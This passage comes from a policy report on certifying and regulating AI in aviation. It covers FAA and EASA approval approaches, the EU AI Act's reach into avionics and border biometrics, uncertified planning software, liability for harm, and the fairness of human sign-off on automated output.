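EASA started with general guidance, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. When an applicant proposes something that existing rules don't cover, the FAA and the applicant agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper.

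Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an agreed method for approving a tool from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising height to pilots. The tool uses a small neural network in place of a conventional calculation that needed more computing power. Collins chose a level D function, in which a mistake would do little harm, and gave the FAA details of the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The method shows that a learned component can fit within the existing approval process, but it is weak evidence that the same method would work for a component that moves the controls.

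The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favours starting with uses like this one. Like EASA, the FAA will begin with models that stay fixed after training, but it differs in how much weight it gives the development process. It wants measurements of the finished model, including its expected error, how strongly it reacts to small changes in its input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. This is reasonable because a company can follow a careful process and still produce a poor network. But measurements cover only the inputs somebody chose to test, so the developer's reasons for choosing them matter too.

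Case-by-case approval is also slow to produce rules that others can follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues want regulators to publish more detailed papers on common uses, so that applicants know what to expect. A bill in the 119th US Congress would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving issue papers and creating stable policy.

A joint standard would help most. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been working on one since 2019, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. It adds a separate cycle for data, training and model testing to the usual development process, and its first version will cover only levels C and D. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked cases are due in mid-2027.

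EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its rules, while the FAA thinks it concentrates too much on process. If the two agencies can't agree, a company may have to prove the same network safe twice. The agencies' leaders have promised regular reviews of certification and flight deck automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026).

Regulators and manufacturers may also use AI to assess evidence. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that the FAA is considering AI for certification projects. In EASA's view, a tool might not need approval if people fully and independently check its output. That exemption should not apply if an engineer only skims an AI-written compliance report before signing it.

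### How the EU's AI Act reaches aircraft and airports

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Most manufacturers of high-risk systems must follow them directly, but for aircraft the Act works mainly through aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that officials must take these requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components. As originally adopted, the article covered airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. An avionics company would therefore show compliance to EASA under aviation rules. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act.

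Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, because training about automation bias did not help people notice events that the automation had missed. A designer could satisfy much of the article with good displays and an override button, even if the overseer had only five seconds to use them.

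The Act applies more directly to face recognition, though its requirements depend on the system's purpose. It treats AI that identifies people for border control as high-risk, but exempts the verification of travel documents. A gate that compares a traveller with their passport photograph would therefore normally be exempt from the high-risk requirements, while a border system that searches a gallery for the traveller's face could be subject to them.

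For remote biometric identification, which recognises people without their active involvement, Article 14 of the EU AI Act normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement at borders if it would be disproportionate. A second check would help most if the first officer were often wrong, but governments have a reason to use the exception when border queues are long.

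The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as border control and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The Council gave its final approval to the amended rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The delay gives EASA a better chance of finishing its second proposal before the requirements apply.

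### Software that nobody certifies

Product certification covers equipment that manufacturers build into aircraft and, in Europe, some of the equipment that controllers use. Much of the software that affects a flight is in neither group. Regulators usually approve the procedure for using it and leave its calculations to the company that uses it.

| Software | What regulators mainly check | What can go wrong within those checks |
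|---|---|---|
| Crew rostering | Duty limits and how the airline manages fatigue | Every duty is legal, but the plan leaves no time for delays |
| Flight planning | The airline's fuel policy | A forecasting error affects hundreds of flights |
| Traffic planning | How the service provider manages changes | A bad forecast fills a sector to its limit |
| Maintenance alerts without credit | The scheduled inspections | Engineers replace healthy parts and begin to ignore alerts |

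There are good reasons not to certify every update to an airline's office software. Certification would cost a great deal, and a roster passes through planners, captains and crew members before anyone flies it. But their review only protects against a bad roster if they have the time and freedom to object. Several such programs can also use up a safety margin together, even if each result complies with the rules. For example, the same captain may have to deal with a roster with ten spare minutes, a fuel load close to the minimum and a full arrival sector.

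EASA's principle for tools would be a better test than whether the software is on board the aircraft. EASA thinks a tool should need approval, in proportion to the risk, if staff rely on its output in safety-related work and nobody checks that output independently. This would cover a fuel calculation that nobody repeats, but not a list of possible routes that a dispatcher reviews.

EASA may be able to apply this principle more widely. The terms of reference for its rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, include the regulations on air operations, which contain the crew duty limits, and those on aerodromes and ground handling. The AI Act could separately apply to some rostering software. It classes AI that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits as high-risk, so a tool that gave night flights to pilots it rated as resistant to fatigue might qualify.

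In the United States, SMART raises an additional problem because the FAA bought and operates the tool and also regulates aviation safety. A separate FAA office oversees the agency's air traffic services, but both report to the same administrator, who personally led the project. Johnsson reported that House Democrats had asked the Government Accountability Office for a review, which would come from outside the FAA.

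### Who answers for harm

A passenger injured on an international flight can usually claim from the airline without finding out who or what made the mistake. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, the airline must pay for proven harm from an accident on board, up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a little over $200,000), even if it was not at fault. Above that amount, it can avoid paying if it proves that it was not negligent or that somebody else alone caused the harm. The airline can then try to recover its money from the manufacturer, a software supplier or an air traffic service.

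Manufacturers are liable for defective products, and a new EU directive counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court may presume one. This could help an injured passenger who cannot examine a neural network. The directive doesn't cover an airline's lost profits, so an airline with a faulty rostering tool would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

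States can be liable for the air traffic services they provide or delegate. After the Überlingen collision, a German court held in 2006 that Germany was responsible, because it had never validly transferred control of that airspace to the Swiss provider. In December 2025 the US government admitted liability for the collision near Washington, citing failures by the Army crew and a controller. Suing a regulator for approving a bad design is much harder. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FAA's choices about how to check aircraft designs were policy decisions, for which the government can't be sued.

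That distinction could matter for SMART. The government can be liable if a controller fails to keep two aircraft safely apart, but a court might treat the decision to deploy the software as policy. Injured passengers would then have a stronger case over the controller's last instruction than over the forecast that led to too many aircraft in the sector.

Employers normally pay compensation for their employees' mistakes, so a person who accepted a system's advice rarely pays the victims. That person can still lose their licence or job, or face prosecution. The SafeTeam Consortium noted that the developer's share of the liability remains undefined when controllers use an AI assistant.

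### What a signature can secure

Many organisations address these problems by requiring a person to approve the machine's output. The best argument for this is that the person can refuse to sign. An airline can't easily pressure a program into releasing an unsafe aircraft, but a certifying engineer, unlike a program, can phone the workshop and insist on seeing the part. An engineer who can ground the aircraft has a reason to ask for better information, and managers have a reason to provide it. A named person can also explain the decision afterwards.

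The objection is that the signature may protect the organisation more than the public. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person near an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the company that designed or bought the system.

Suppose flight-planning software gets the fuel wrong in one plan in 10,000. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would have about 36 wrong plans a year. A dispatcher who releases 4,000 flights a year would see one every two and a half years on average, and it would look like any other plan. The dispatcher doesn't have time to repeat each calculation, and the threat of punishment wouldn't change that. Pilots in the experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers were no more careful when the researchers made them accountable.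 The supplier could remove the error from every plan with one correction, so it should bear much of the cost of leaving it there.

Regulators differ on who is accountable for AI. Under one of the FAA's principles, it is the people who design and develop it. EASA's 2024 guidance keeps the end user accountable for operations throughout Level 2, even where the system makes some decisions itself. These positions are compatible if developers are accountable for the design and users for how they use it. But the controller who has five seconds to stop each automatic message would then be accountable for messages they had no time to assess.

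The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and always keep ultimate responsibility. It also wants systems whose reasoning users can follow. Without such systems, leaving ultimate responsibility with pilots would be unfair, because the captain would be responsible for a decision that software had already made.

Courts sometimes hold people responsible other than the one closest to an accident. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic provider of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision. The controller who had been on duty was already dead, killed in 2004 by a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision.

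A signature would be fairer if it covered only what the person could check. A maintenance engineer's signature already works this way, covering only the repair. A dispatcher could sign for the weather, the alternate airports and the decision to go, while a manager signed for the version of the software that calculated the fuel. If that calculation were wrong, investigators would start with the manager, who could have had the software corrected for every flight.
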